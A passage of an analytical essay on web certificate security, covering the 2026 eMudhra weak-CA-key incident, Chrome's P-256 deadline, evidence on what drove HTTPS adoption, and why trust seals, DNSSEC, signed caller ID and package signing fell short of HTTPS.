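On Saturday 17 October 2026 a researcher who goes by Wayne told the main root programmes that he had the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA. As proof, he had signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key. Six of the keys could be used to issue certificates for websites, and the other two to issue certificates for signing software.

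Wayne had not broken into anything. The keys were elliptic-curve keys on a standard curve called P-384. The private key is a whole number *d*, and the public key is the point *d* × *G*, which is *d* copies of a fixed point *G* that everyone uses, added together under the curve's special arithmetic. Computing the public key from *d* is easy, but recovering *d* from the public key is impractical if *d* is a random 384-bit number, because there are about 10¹¹⁵ possibilities.

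All eight of eMudhra's private keys were below 256, and one of them was 4. To find a key this small, an attacker computes 1 × *G*, 2 × *G*, 3 × *G* and so on until the result matches the public key in the certificate. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) recovered all eight on his laptop in under a second. Anyone could have done the same at any time in the previous 17 months and then forged a certificate for any website, whereas DigiNotar's intruder had needed access to that company's machines. In *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*, Hanno (2026) writes that no keys that could issue trusted web certificates had ever been fully compromised before.

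The error dates from 30 April 2025, when eMudhra held a key ceremony, the formal procedure in which a CA creates its signing keys. According to the company's preliminary account, quoted in Hochstein's *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (2026), the first keys were sound. But some customers wanted their certificates issued from data centres in the United States and Europe, so the staff also rehearsed encrypting the keys for transport and decrypting them. Because of a flaw in the script, this produced weak keys with the same labels as the good ones, and eMudhra issued the certificates for the weak keys by mistake.

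eMudhra also sent the weak public keys to Sectigo, which signed them with one of its own roots. Software that trusted Sectigo's root would therefore accept eMudhra's weak keys even if it had never included eMudhra on its list of trusted authorities.

The main browsers reacted within hours. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) gives the time of Wayne's report as 18:05 UTC, and Chrome blocked the keys that evening. Mozilla received its report at 20:06 and had finished blocking the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's post to Mozilla's policy mailing list, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Neither browser needed an update or a restart. Apple blocked the certificates on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

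Certificate Transparency offers some reassurance about the preceding months. No website certificate from the six weak keys ever appeared in the logs, and Chrome rejects unlogged certificates by default, so a forgery would not have worked there. But an attacker targeting software that ignores the logs would have had no reason to log a forgery, so the lack of log entries doesn't prove that nobody used the keys.

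Programs other than browsers, such as tools that download code, install updates or connect one server to another, typically keep their own copy of a root list and check neither the logs nor whether a CA has cancelled a certificate. When eMudhra and Sectigo cancelled the eight intermediates, these programs went on accepting them. Each needed a new root list or a specific block to reject them. A status page by Jackson (2026), *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, listed fixes for Ubuntu, Go and Python's certifi package, among others, while those for Node.js and the PHP tool Composer were still pending. Even on a Mac, where Apple had blocked the certificates, the built-in download tool curl used a separate list that Apple had not updated.

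Old devices and forgotten servers may never get a fix. The weak intermediate certificates don't expire until April 2040, as Brian Fox of the software security company Sonatype pointed out to Greig (2026) in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*.

On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to leave the global website certificate business voluntarily. The chairman said that the business brought in only 1% of revenue and blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* later reported that eight more of the company's CAs had been revoked and that Microsoft had withdrawn trust.

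### What the audits missed

eMudhra said the weak keys had survived two independent audits. Auditors of a CA mostly look at procedures: whether the ceremony followed its script, whether the right people attended, whether a sample of records is in order. They can't read a private key out of secure hardware, and a public key made from the number 4 looks like any other point on the curve. The signing request passed Sectigo's checks too.

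In November 2025 a contributor to badkeys, Hanno's tool for finding insecure public keys, suggested testing for very small private keys. Hanno already had a script that computed the public keys for private keys up to 16, and he regularly ran badkeys on a public database of all the CAs' certificates. Adding the script's output to badkeys would have exposed the key with *d* = 4, but he looked for a more elegant method, got busy with other work, and eleven months passed. A similar tool from Google already included some checks on elliptic-curve keys.

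The earlier failures follow the same pattern. DigiNotar had passed its audits while running unpatched servers without antivirus software, and a single administrator's password gave access to all its certificate-issuing machines. Researchers found Symantec's improper certificates by reading the logs. In 2016 the Chinese CA WoSign turned out to have backdated certificates to get round a ban on an obsolete algorithm. It had also secretly bought StartCom, the CA that had offered free certificates before Let's Encrypt. Browsers stopped trusting both companies, and Mozilla stopped accepting audits from the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, which had audited WoSign.

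Part of the reason may be that CAs hire and pay their own auditors. But a more independent auditor who inspected the same paperwork would probably have missed eMudhra's keys too. Wayne, Ayer and Google's engineers succeeded because they could test the certificates themselves, without the CA's permission.

### The P-256 deadline

Chrome has decided to reject CA keys on the P-256 curve, a smaller relative of P-384, from 15 March 2027, for reasons unrelated to misconduct. About 25% of unexpired certificates depend on such a key by Chrome's count, and 23% by Hurst's. Eight owners hold the 340 CA certificates that use these keys. Google's own CA accounts for 15.2 of Hurst's 23 percentage points, Sectigo for 5.8 and SSL.com for 2.0. Let's Encrypt is unaffected because its elliptic-curve roots and intermediates use 384-bit keys.

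Few site operators should notice the change. Nearly all the affected certificates will expire before the deadline, and a CA that has a suitable chain can use it to issue replacements at the normal renewal. The CAs will do most of the work. Google's CA has no intermediate certificate that uses a larger elliptic curve, so it must create one or use RSA, an older type of key, instead.

The rule doesn't yet apply to a site's own key, even if that key also uses P-256. It makes sense to replace the CA keys first, because an attacker who breaks a CA's key can impersonate any site, not just one.

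The deadline follows a warning from the US government. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to cryptography that can resist quantum computers. In a joint statement, the agency and two other government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect cryptography now in use. Neither document named an algorithm. According to Hurst, Mozilla has described a significant advance in breaking at least one widely used public-key system with ordinary computers.

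The public does not know which system that is, how the attack works or how much computing power it needs. Google did not mention any finding when it announced the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to their results.

Chrome's move from P-256 to P-384 would do little against a quantum computer, which cryptographers expected to break both curves at about the same time. The move makes more sense if somebody has found a faster attack for ordinary computers that the larger curve can still withstand. Hurst, who founded Google's CA, thinks the rule supports the view that the NSA was warning about 256-bit curves. This is still an inference, and outsiders cannot tell whether the March deadline is needlessly early or dangerously late. With eMudhra, by contrast, anyone who doubted the browser makers could test the keys in a second.

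CAs are also preparing for quantum computers. Let's Encrypt aims to offer Merkle Tree Certificates to everyone in early February 2027 (*Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations*, 2026). Quantum-resistant signatures are large, so the CA will put many certificates into one tree, sign only the top, and give each certificate a proof that it is in the tree. This also closes the gap in Certificate Transparency, because each certificate will carry proof that it is in the log instead of a log's promise to add it.

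### Adoption and reliability

CA failures did little to make sites adopt HTTPS. DigiNotar collapsed in 2011, and four years later most pages in Chrome still loaded over HTTP. When browsers stopped trusting a CA, only sites that already used HTTPS had to replace certificates, so if distrust affected adoption at all, it may have made HTTPS look like a risk.

The response to the failures did not increase the number of certificates on the web, but it made each one stronger evidence of who controlled a site. The forged DigiNotar certificate for Google worked for seven weeks, until a user happened to complain. Google found the Symantec one in the logs within days. Today's browsers reject certificates that aren't in the public logs, so an attacker who wanted to repeat the Iranian interception would have to use a forged certificate that anyone could find there. Nobody can count the attacks that this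 has deterred. It also protects only software that checks the logs, and most of the programs that were slow to block eMudhra do not.

### Who holds the root programmes to account

Four companies can close a CA's website business without the agreement of any court or regulator. Google's position is particularly awkward because it runs the most popular browser and one of the largest CAs, so it could gain customers from any competitor it expels. Expulsion can also have national consequences. eMudhra was one of very few Indian CAs on the major browsers' lists, and India's IT ministry defended it, complaining of "fear mongering" on social media. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public record of the incident, includes reports that two Indian government websites had stopped loading in Firefox.

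The European Union has tried to limit this power. A 2024 law obliges browsers to recognise website certificates from issuers that member states have approved. Hundreds of security researchers objected to a draft, warning that if browsers were not free to remove a CA, a government could use it to intercept its citizens' traffic. The final text lets browser makers take precautionary measures when they have well-founded security concerns.

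Defenders of the root programmes can cite their record in using their power. The evidence against Symantec, Entrust and eMudhra was public, and anybody could check much of it. The four programmes decide separately but have mostly agreed on the serious cases. A browser maker that expelled a sound CA would break sites for its own users, who could switch to a competitor. Under Google's P-256 rule, its own CA has more certificates to replace than any other CA. When governments have intervened, as the Dutch government did over DigiNotar, they have done so to keep a failed CA's certificates working for longer.

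This is a strong case that the programmes have made good decisions so far, but a weaker one that they would be held to account for a bad decision. An expelled CA has nobody independent to appeal to. The defence also relies heavily on public evidence. Such evidence existed for the eight eMudhra keys, but Google has not provided any for the P-256 deadline.

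## How much each lever contributed

Most accounts of why HTTPS spread come from people who helped to spread it. ISRG's *2019 Annual Report* (2019), for example, gives Let's Encrypt a "pivotal role" in raising the encrypted share of page loads from 39% to more than 80% in four years. Over roughly the same period browsers introduced warnings, several giant sites switched, and the public learned a good deal about spying on the internet. Each of these could be the main cause, and each implies something that the record could contradict:

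- If lower cost did it, growth should have picked up after Let's Encrypt opened in December 2015, mainly among small sites.
- If browser pressure did it, growth should have picked up when operators heard about the "Not secure" labels or saw them.
- If a few large platforms did it, HTTPS use should have jumped when particular companies switched, and countries should differ according to which sites are popular there.
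- If surveillance and tampering scandals did it, sites should have moved soon after the scandals, whether or not certificates were cheap.

### Surveillance and tampering

In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, an add-on for Firefox. Many sites at the time encrypted only the login page. After login, the browser identified the user with a cookie sent over plain HTTP, which anyone on the same open wifi could copy. Firesheep listed the people nearby who were logged in to sites such as Facebook and Twitter, and let anyone running it open their accounts with a double click.

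From June 2013, newspapers published documents that the contractor Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. The documents described bulk collection of internet traffic, including traffic on links between Google's data centres. In 2014 the IETF declared that mass monitoring is an attack and that protocol designers should counter it where possible. Tollman (2015) quoted the declaration to web developers in a talk on setting up HTTPS.

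Tampering with web traffic came to public attention at about the same time. Felt and colleagues cite reports from 2014 and 2015 that Verizon was adding a tracking code to its mobile customers' web requests, and that another company was inserting advertisements into web pages on behalf of American cable providers. They also cite the Great Cannon, a system in China that altered unencrypted traffic to make visitors' browsers flood sites its operators wanted offline with requests. These cases gave campaigners an argument for encrypting even pages that contained nothing secret.

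The scandals fit the behaviour of the largest sites fairly well. Twitter made HTTPS its default in February 2012, and Facebook and Google Search followed in 2013. *You, the Web and Your Device* shows that YouTube moved much of its traffic in 2014. Wikipedia switched in 2015, three months after its parent foundation sued the NSA. These changes all came before Let's Encrypt opened or Chrome labelled any page, so neither free certificates nor labels can explain them.

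Some moves toward HTTPS came before Firesheep or the Snowden disclosures, though. Gmail made HTTPS its default in January 2010, nine months before Firesheep. Facebook began moving users over in late 2012, before the Snowden disclosures. The founders of Let's Encrypt set up ISRG in May 2013, according to Aas and colleagues, a few weeks before the first Snowden story. *Rigorous statistical analysis of HTTPS reachability* (2017) describes an EFF browser extension as a defence against spying "in the post-Snowden era", but EFF released it in 2010. The disclosures probably sped up work that engineers had already begun.

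The disclosures also did little for small sites. In June 2016, three years after they began, only about 13% of the domains studied in *You, the Web and Your Device* used HTTPS even partly.

### What the timing shows

Of the hundred top non-Google sites that Google tracked, 24% used HTTPS by default in February 2016 and 44% did a year later. Chrome's first labels didn't appear until January 2017, so visitors' reactions to them can't explain much of the rise. But site operators had known since December 2014 that Chrome's engineers wanted to label HTTP pages, and since September 2016 that the first labels would come in January.

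Dates alone can't show how much that knowledge mattered. A shop that switched in November 2016 may have wanted to avoid the January label, or its advertising suppliers may just have become ready, and a scan would find the same change in the same month either way. Large migrations also take a long time, and CNET's took most of a year even after it restarted. If other large sites were similar, many that switched in 2016 had decided to switch before Chrome gave a date.

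Later figures from Google allow a rough check. It counted 37 of the hundred sites on HTTPS by default in October 2016 and 71 a year later. If the list and the test stayed the same, sites switched about twice as fast once the labels were visible: about 1.6 a month before October 2016, 1.8 a month from then until February 2017, and 3.4 a month over the next eight months.

Aas and colleagues followed a much larger group, about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019. Their counts of sites without a certificate show a similar change of pace:

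| Period | Sites without HTTPS at the start | Net number that gained it | Share of the remainder gaining it per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2017 | 56,280 | 7,769 | 1.1% |
| February 2017 to January 2018 | 48,511 | 18,396 | 3.4% |
| January 2018 to January 2019 | 30,115 | 9,753 | 2.7% |

Free certificates were available throughout, yet these sites adopted HTTPS about three times as fast in the year after the first warning labels as in the year before. This is the best evidence that warnings mattered. It also suggests that price was not the only thing holding established sites back.

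The evidence is still weak, because other things improved around then. For instance, third-party suppliers were moving to HTTPS quickly, which removed an obstacle for sites with advertising. HTTPS support also grew faster in 2016 across the full million-site list, which includes many newer and less popular sites, than among established sites. It rose from 30% to 40% in ten months on the full list, compared with 60% to 66% in thirteen months for the established group. Free certificates may have helped more among sites that Aas and colleagues' sample leaves out.

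### The study of small sites

*HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) examines how small sites with HTTPS differed from those without it. The researchers, from Google and the University of California, San Diego, scanned a list of the million most popular sites on 31 August 2017. HTTPS worked on 60% of the top 10,000 sites and 45% of the other 990,000, which they treated as the "long tail".

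The researchers first tested whether newer sites were more likely to have HTTPS. They used mutual information, which here ranges from 0, if a site's age doesn't help predict whether it has HTTPS, to 1, if age predicts it perfectly. For long-tail domains, dated by when they were first registered, the score was 0.003. Small samples that the researchers dated by hand scored higher, but mutual information tends to come out too high in small samples. How recently a site had been updated also made almost no difference.

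A site's server software was an equally poor predictor of whether it used HTTPS. Certbot could automate HTTPS on only some kinds of server, but sites on those servers were hardly more likely to have it. This counts against the claim that lower costs drove adoption.

The choice of hosting company mattered much more. The researchers signed up with eight providers as ordinary customers and tried to set up an HTTPS site on each.

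| Where the site was hosted | Long-tail sites with HTTPS | What a new customer got |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 80.6% | Free and automatic |
| Amazon | 60.0% | Free on most services, but the customer had to set it up |
| Google | 59.2% | Free, and automatic on some services |
| Digital Ocean | 50.7% | Customers arranged their own certificate |
| OVH | 49.2% | Free and automatic |
| The site owner's own servers | 25.4% | Owners arranged their own certificate |
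| GoDaddy | 23.8% | Usually an extra charge |

Mirian and colleagues conclude that free, automatic HTTPS from hosts could greatly increase adoption. Cloudflare and GoDaddy fit that conclusion well, but the hosts in the middle of the table don't. Digital Ocean's customers had to set up HTTPS themselves, yet they had it about as often as OVH's customers, who got it automatically on new sites. Digital Ocean rents out bare virtual servers, so its customers are presumably more skilled. The study also can't rule out that people who wanted HTTPS chose a host that offered it.

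Small sites did care about price. Let's Encrypt had issued the certificates for 17% of long-tail sites with HTTPS, but only 4% of top sites with HTTPS. Among sites that changed CA, 29% of those in the long tail moved to Let's Encrypt, compared with 7.7% of top sites. These figures show that small sites liked a free certificate once they had decided to use HTTPS, but they are weaker evidence that price had stopped other small sites from adopting it. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) adds a little support for that second claim, since it found that Let's Encrypt was reaching the cheaper end of the hosting market in its first year.

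Even customers who could easily pay for certificates valued saving labour. The Bavarian government's IT centre told ISRG that it had adopted Let's Encrypt mainly because renewing 1,500 certificates a year was becoming more work.

A few hosts could not have spread HTTPS across the long tail by themselves. The shares that Mirian and colleagues report imply that if the ten largest hosts in the study had given HTTPS to every customer, adoption in the long tail would have risen from 45% by only about 12 percentage points. Most of the other sites without HTTPS were scattered across some 53,000 smaller providers.

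### Differences between countries

Let's Encrypt charged nothing in any country, and Chrome showed the same labels everywhere, so neither can easily explain why HTTPS use differed so much between countries. In February 2017, HTTPS accounted for 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows in the United States, 58% in India, 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. HTTPS support among popular sites doesn't explain the gap either. Of the 100 most popular sites in each country, 75% supported HTTPS in South Korea and 68% in India.

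Felt and colleagues suggest that people spend most of their time on the first few sites in such a list. This explanation fits very small countries such as Tuvalu, where 90% of Chrome's page loads used HTTPS, perhaps because people there have few local sites to visit and spend their time on Google and Facebook.

Japan then came close to a natural experiment when Rakuten, Cookpad, Ameblo and Yahoo Japan all made large moves towards HTTPS in 2017. According to Google, the HTTPS share in Japan rose 24 points in a year, from 31% to 55%, while the American share rose 14 points. This is good evidence that a few companies can change what most users experience. It doesn't explain why those companies acted when they did, since large sites need a reason to switch just as small ones do.

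The country figures only slightly support the surveillance explanation. Germany, where the Snowden disclosures caused a serious political row, had the highest HTTPS support of the thirteen national lists, at 86%. But the United States had 81% and Russia and Mexico each had 80%, a difference of five or six sites on lists of a hundred.

### What the plateau shows

HTTPS stopped gaining much ground in Chrome around 2020, although certificates were free and Chrome labelled every HTTP page. Willison notes in *10 Years of Let's Encrypt* that the service went from issuing a million certificates a day in September 2018 to frequently issuing ten million a day in late 2025. But in the figures Let's Encrypt publishes, HTTPS accounted for about 80% of Firefox page loads in both 2019 and late 2025. Other measurements of Firefox give a higher share.

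Some of the remaining HTTP traffic went to private addresses, which the levers could not affect. Most of the rest went to sites whose operators could have switched but had not. A Chrome team post, reproduced in *Google Chrome moving towards HTTPS by default*, describes "a stubborn 5-10% of traffic" on HTTP and calls the address-bar label insufficient.

In 2025 the team contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic, and Thompson and colleagues expected them to be able to switch to HTTPS before the permission prompt arrived a year later. These companies had ignored free certificates for a decade and labels for seven years. A direct request, backed by a deadline and a more serious penalty, seems to have worked better.

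The number of sites redirecting to HTTPS kept growing after 2020, but slowly. In Helme's crawls, it rose by about 100,000 a year between 2015 and 2020, and by about 20,000 a year from then until June 2026. Some slowdown was inevitable because so few sites were left to convert. The plateau therefore shows that cheap certificates and labels had limits, but it isn't evidence that they were weak earlier.

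### How Google described its strategy

Google worked on several levers at once. *Inside "MOAR TLS"* (Schechter, 2017) describes a Google project that looked for the main obstacles to HTTPS and dealt with them methodically. Around the same time, Felt and Schechter wrote that Google wanted to make the move to HTTPS "a no-brainer", with business benefits beyond security.

In late 2016, the Chrome engineer Stark presented all the levers together to web developers in *Real Talk About HTTPS*. Stark started with what sites stood to gain. The BBC had said that the location finders on its weather and travel pages would stop working without HTTPS. Weather.com had found that HTTPS added about 50 milliseconds to a page load, but that turning on HTTP/2 a month later saved about 250. Stark then covered free certificates and the obstacles that Google had removed, including advertisements that did not work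 over HTTPS and uncertainty about search traffic. Stark discussed the labels planned for January near the end.

Combining levers makes it hard to divide the credit. Suppose the chess club's treasurer would spend at most one evening getting rid of a "Not secure" label. In 2015, HTTPS would have taken her two evenings and $69, so a label would not have persuaded her to switch. In 2016, with a free certificate, it took half an hour, but there was no label, so she did nothing. In 2018, it took half an hour and there was a label, so she switched. If either the free certificate or the label had been missing, she would have stayed on HTTP. Each can therefore be given full credit for her switch, so the credit due to different levers needn't add up to 100%.

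Felt and colleagues, several of whom worked on Chrome, attributed the growth among small sites in 2016 to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace. They did not credit browser warnings, which had just begun.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates the effect of one lever, but Chrome's gradual rollout of the labels would make such a study possible. HTTP pages with password or card fields got the label at least nine months before most others. A researcher could compare how quickly small sites with and without those fields switched to HTTPS.

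If the warnings worked, sites with and without password forms should have moved to HTTPS at similar rates until September 2016, and then the sites with forms should have pulled ahead. A gap that opened in September would suggest that the announcement was enough, while one that opened only in January would suggest that operators responded to the label itself, or to visitors who had seen it. If no gap opened, the first labels probably did little. Schechter reported a 23% fall in visits to HTTP pages with such forms, but not how visits to HTTP pages without them changed over the same months.

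Hosting companies introduced free certificates at different times, so comparing hosts could test the effect of cost. Adoption would jump wherever a host turned on HTTPS for everybody. A more informative test would use hosts that offered free certificates but left customers to turn on HTTPS themselves, and check whether those customers did so sooner than customers of hosts that still charged. The effect of the scandals would be hardest to test, because every operator heard the news at about the same time.

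### A graded judgement

The ranking depends on whether we want to explain what users experienced or what site operators did, so the table grades each cause on both.

| Cause | Effect on page loads | Effect on the number of sites | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites switching | Very large | Small | High |
| Free, automated certificates | Moderate | Very large | High |
| Browser warnings | Moderate | Large from 2017 | Medium |
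| Surveillance and tampering | Large, through the biggest sites | Small | Low |
| Restricted features and HTTP/2 | Moderate | Small | Low |
| Search ranking | Small | Small | Medium |
| US federal order | Very small | Large, but only among federal sites | High |
| Distrust of failed CAs | None visible | None visible | Medium |

Of the deliberate levers, free, automated certificates contributed the most. Hundreds of millions of small sites would hardly have paid even $69 a year each, and their hosts could not have managed the certificates by hand. Warnings came second. They probably turned encryption from a cheap option into something established sites felt they had to adopt, though the evidence is mostly that adoption sped up in 2017. The confidence in the large sites' effect applies only to what happened after they switched. Why they switched is much less certain, and scandals, new features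 and their own engineers' convictions could each have been decisive at different companies.

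## When a signed mark becomes both common and useful

HTTPS certificates became nearly universal and kept their meaning as they spread. Many other marks either spread but turned out to mean little, or stayed meaningful but rare. Website trust seals, signed domain records, signed caller ID and signed software packages have each fallen short of HTTPS in a different way.

### When a mark carries information

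Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives a simple test from Bayes' rule, the formula for how evidence should change a belief. Seeing a seal should raise a visitor's confidence in a site only if trustworthy sites carry it more often than untrustworthy ones do:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

A missing mark can also be evidence of a fake, and that evidence is stronger when the mark is more common. Suppose 1% of the emails that claim to come from a bank are fake, and forgers cannot get the bank's mark. If only 10% of the bank's real emails carry the mark, an email without it has a 1.1% chance of being fake, so its absence means almost nothing. If 99% of the real ones carry it, an email without it has a 50% chance of being fake. But if forgers can get the mark as easily as the bank can, checking for it is pointless however common it becomes.

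### Trust seals on websites

In the late 1990s, organisations such as TRUSTe began letting websites display a seal if the sites followed certain rules, mostly about privacy. The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

Edelman compared the membership lists with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a test machine to look for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of those without one. A visitor who knew these figures would have trusted a site less on seeing the seal.

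Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. If the checks are weak, the sites that most need to look honest will be most eager to get a seal. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and charged up to $7,999 a year, so it lost revenue whenever it turned a site away. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years. Of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003, it concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its membership also seems to have got worse. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 did.

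TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Its rules also didn't limit how much email a site sent or what software it bundled, so a site could obey them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) These points fairly answer the charge that TRUSTe ignored its own rules. But they offer little reassurance to visitors who took the seal as a sign of honest dealing, and TRUSTe's own marketing quoted a customer saying that the seal built visitors' confidence.

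A rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau (BBB) had stricter checks, and required sites to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample failed, compared with about 7 expected at the rate for other sites. The difference is encouraging but not statistically significant. The checks were also slow, and BBB had issued 631 of these seals by the time it closed the scheme to new applicants.

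### DNSSEC

Someone who can forge DNS replies can send a browser to the wrong server. DNSSEC (DNS Security Extensions) adds signatures to the replies. A domain's operator signs its records with an everyday key, and signs that key with a longer-lived master key. The registry one level up, such as the one that runs .org, publishes a signed fingerprint of the master key. The DNS root, which has been signed since 2010 according to Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, does the same for the registry's key. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can check this chain of signatures and reject a reply that fails the check.

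APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that in 2025 about 36% of users' lookups went through a resolver that checks DNSSEC signatures, but only 7% of domains had a complete chain for the resolver to check.

The operator of an unsigned domain gains little by signing it and takes on a new risk. Whenever the master key changes, someone must send the new fingerprint to the registry, often by hand through the company that sold the domain. If they get the order or timing wrong, the domain stops working for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. If the operator never signs, the domain keeps working, because resolvers can't reject unsigned domains when 93% of all domains are unsigned.

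One recent change penalises operators who try to use DNSSEC but make mistakes. Since 3 March 2026, DigiCert has refused to issue a certificate if it finds DNSSEC errors on the domain, according to Realtime Register's *DigiCert DNSSEC validation update*. A domain that has never used DNSSEC passes this check. DigiCert has a good reason, since an attack would also show up as a broken signature. But Chrome's designers, faced with a similar choice, took care not to mark a slightly faulty HTTPS page as worse than an HTTP one.

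Technical skill doesn't explain which organizations sign their domains with DNSSEC. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* reports a test of 905 domains in twelve sectors. DNSSEC was in use on 33.8% of government domains outside the United States, 20.4% of the largest cloud companies' domains, and 2.9% of sports brands' domains. The samples are small, but the cloud companies could certainly manage the keys if they had a strong reason to.

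The work could be automated. Registries for country domains such as .ch, .cz and .se already collect new fingerprints automatically, which APNIC compares with Let's Encrypt. The registry for .com, which has 42% of the world's domains, needs approval from ICANN, the body that oversees such domains, before it can do the same. Automation would remove most of the labour and risk, but operators who did nothing would still face no penalty.

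### Signed caller ID

US law requires phone carriers to sign caller ID, because fraudsters had long been able to display any number they liked. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the carrier that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed token containing the calling number and a grade for how much the carrier knows about the caller. The carrier that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the grade when deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

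| Grade | What the signing carrier asserts | Robocalls among calls with this grade, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and that the customer may use this number | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use the number | 3.8% |
| C | It does not know the caller, for example because the call came from abroad | 7.8% |

These figures come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which draws on calls received by hundreds of carriers that use the company's software. Robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls, so an A-grade call was half as likely as the average one to be a robocall. The grade therefore narrowly passes Edelman's test. Only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, partly because the system doesn't work on older telephone equipment.

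A swindler who rents a number in the ordinary way can properly receive an A grade for unwelcome calls, just as a swindler who registers a domain can get a certificate. A more serious failure is that carriers give A grades to callers who have no right to the number. The clearest evidence is in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator. It cites data from early 2025 on calls from invalid numbers, which no customer can have had the right to use. Certain large carriers had given an A to about 8% of these calls, and smaller carriers to 57%. In another case, the carrier Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice, because its customer had certified a right to use the numbers.

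No software can check what a carrier knows about its customer, and carriers earn more when they carry more calls. Expelling carriers would be the obvious remedy, since one company's analysis traced 90% of problem calls to 45 of them. But the governing authority told FCC staff that, except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data, it had never on its own initiative permanently withdrawn a carrier's right to sign calls. It had acted when the FCC took enforcement action. The FCC knew of no certificate issuer that the authority had suspended or removed.

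After the FCC struck many carriers off a compulsory register, the authority looked for carriers that should also lose the right to sign. It found 52 candidates and removed only a few, according to its own report (STI-GA, 2026). The report explains that a carrier may let one registration lapse because it has another, perhaps under an affiliate's name. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it also shows how easily a bad carrier might return under a new name. In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter vetting and a ban on accepting unsigned calls over internet-based networks.

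### Signed software packages

Most software includes packages downloaded from public registries. A signature can show who published a package and that nobody has altered it since. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared registries with different policies.

| Registry | Policy on signing | Items signed in 2023 | Signatures that were valid |
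|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Compulsory | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Optional, then withdrawn in May | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | Optional | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Signatures were common where registries required them and valid where the signing tools were good, but no registry had both a requirement and good tools. Docker Hub's score is perfect partly because its tool won't upload a bad signature. Maven's score is somewhat too low because signatures whose keys have since expired are counted as invalid. Even so, if most users' software had refused bad signatures, publishers would presumably have fixed them.

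Schorlemmer and colleagues found no effect on signing from famous attacks on software suppliers or from the government orders that followed. Similarly, few small websites moved to HTTPS after the Snowden disclosures. Publishers who had signed before were far more likely to sign again. On PyPI, 42.6% of items that followed a signed item in the same package were signed, compared with 1.25% of all items. The researchers interpret this as evidence that starting is the hard part, but the same pattern would appear if some publishers cared more about signing than others.

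PyPI then replaced its old signatures with a system closer to Let's Encrypt. If a project publishes through a supported build service, the standard publishing tool creates an attestation automatically. Sigstore, the project behind the signing technology, says maintainers have no keys to manage. PyPI checks each attestation at upload and rejects any it can't verify. It adopted this rule after finding that many of the old signatures couldn't be verified (PyPI, 2024). PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of uploads in 2025 carried an attestation. The share of packages is lower, presumably because actively maintained projects upload most often. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found attestations on the latest release of only 2.0–6.6% of packages across PyPI and three other registries.

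The new attestations record which source code repository and automated build process produced a package. They don't show that the package is harmless, and attackers exploited this in May 2026. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools, and a badly configured automatic check ran their code with the project's privileges. The code planted files in a storage area that the release process later used. When that process ran, the files read a login token from the machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious package files to the npm registry.

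All 84 had valid attestations that correctly named TanStack's repository and build process. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an analysis by the group that sets standards for such records, says that properly isolating jobs in the build service would have blocked this route. Isolation would not help against an attacker who takes over the source code. According to Unit 42, a security research team, an attacker did that in June with a Red Hat employee's account and published at least 32 malicious packages, again with valid attestations.

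A missing attestation is also hard to interpret. The installation tool pnpm has an optional rule that refuses any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tried the rule on the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages. It blocked 16, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

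The rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases from past attacks, but the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding the missing evidence. In a wider count of attacked npm packages, only 17.5% had any earlier evidence to compare with. Refusing to install any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 without using signatures.

### Five conditions

HTTPS met five conditions that the other schemes met only in part:

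- A machine can check the property at the moment of use.
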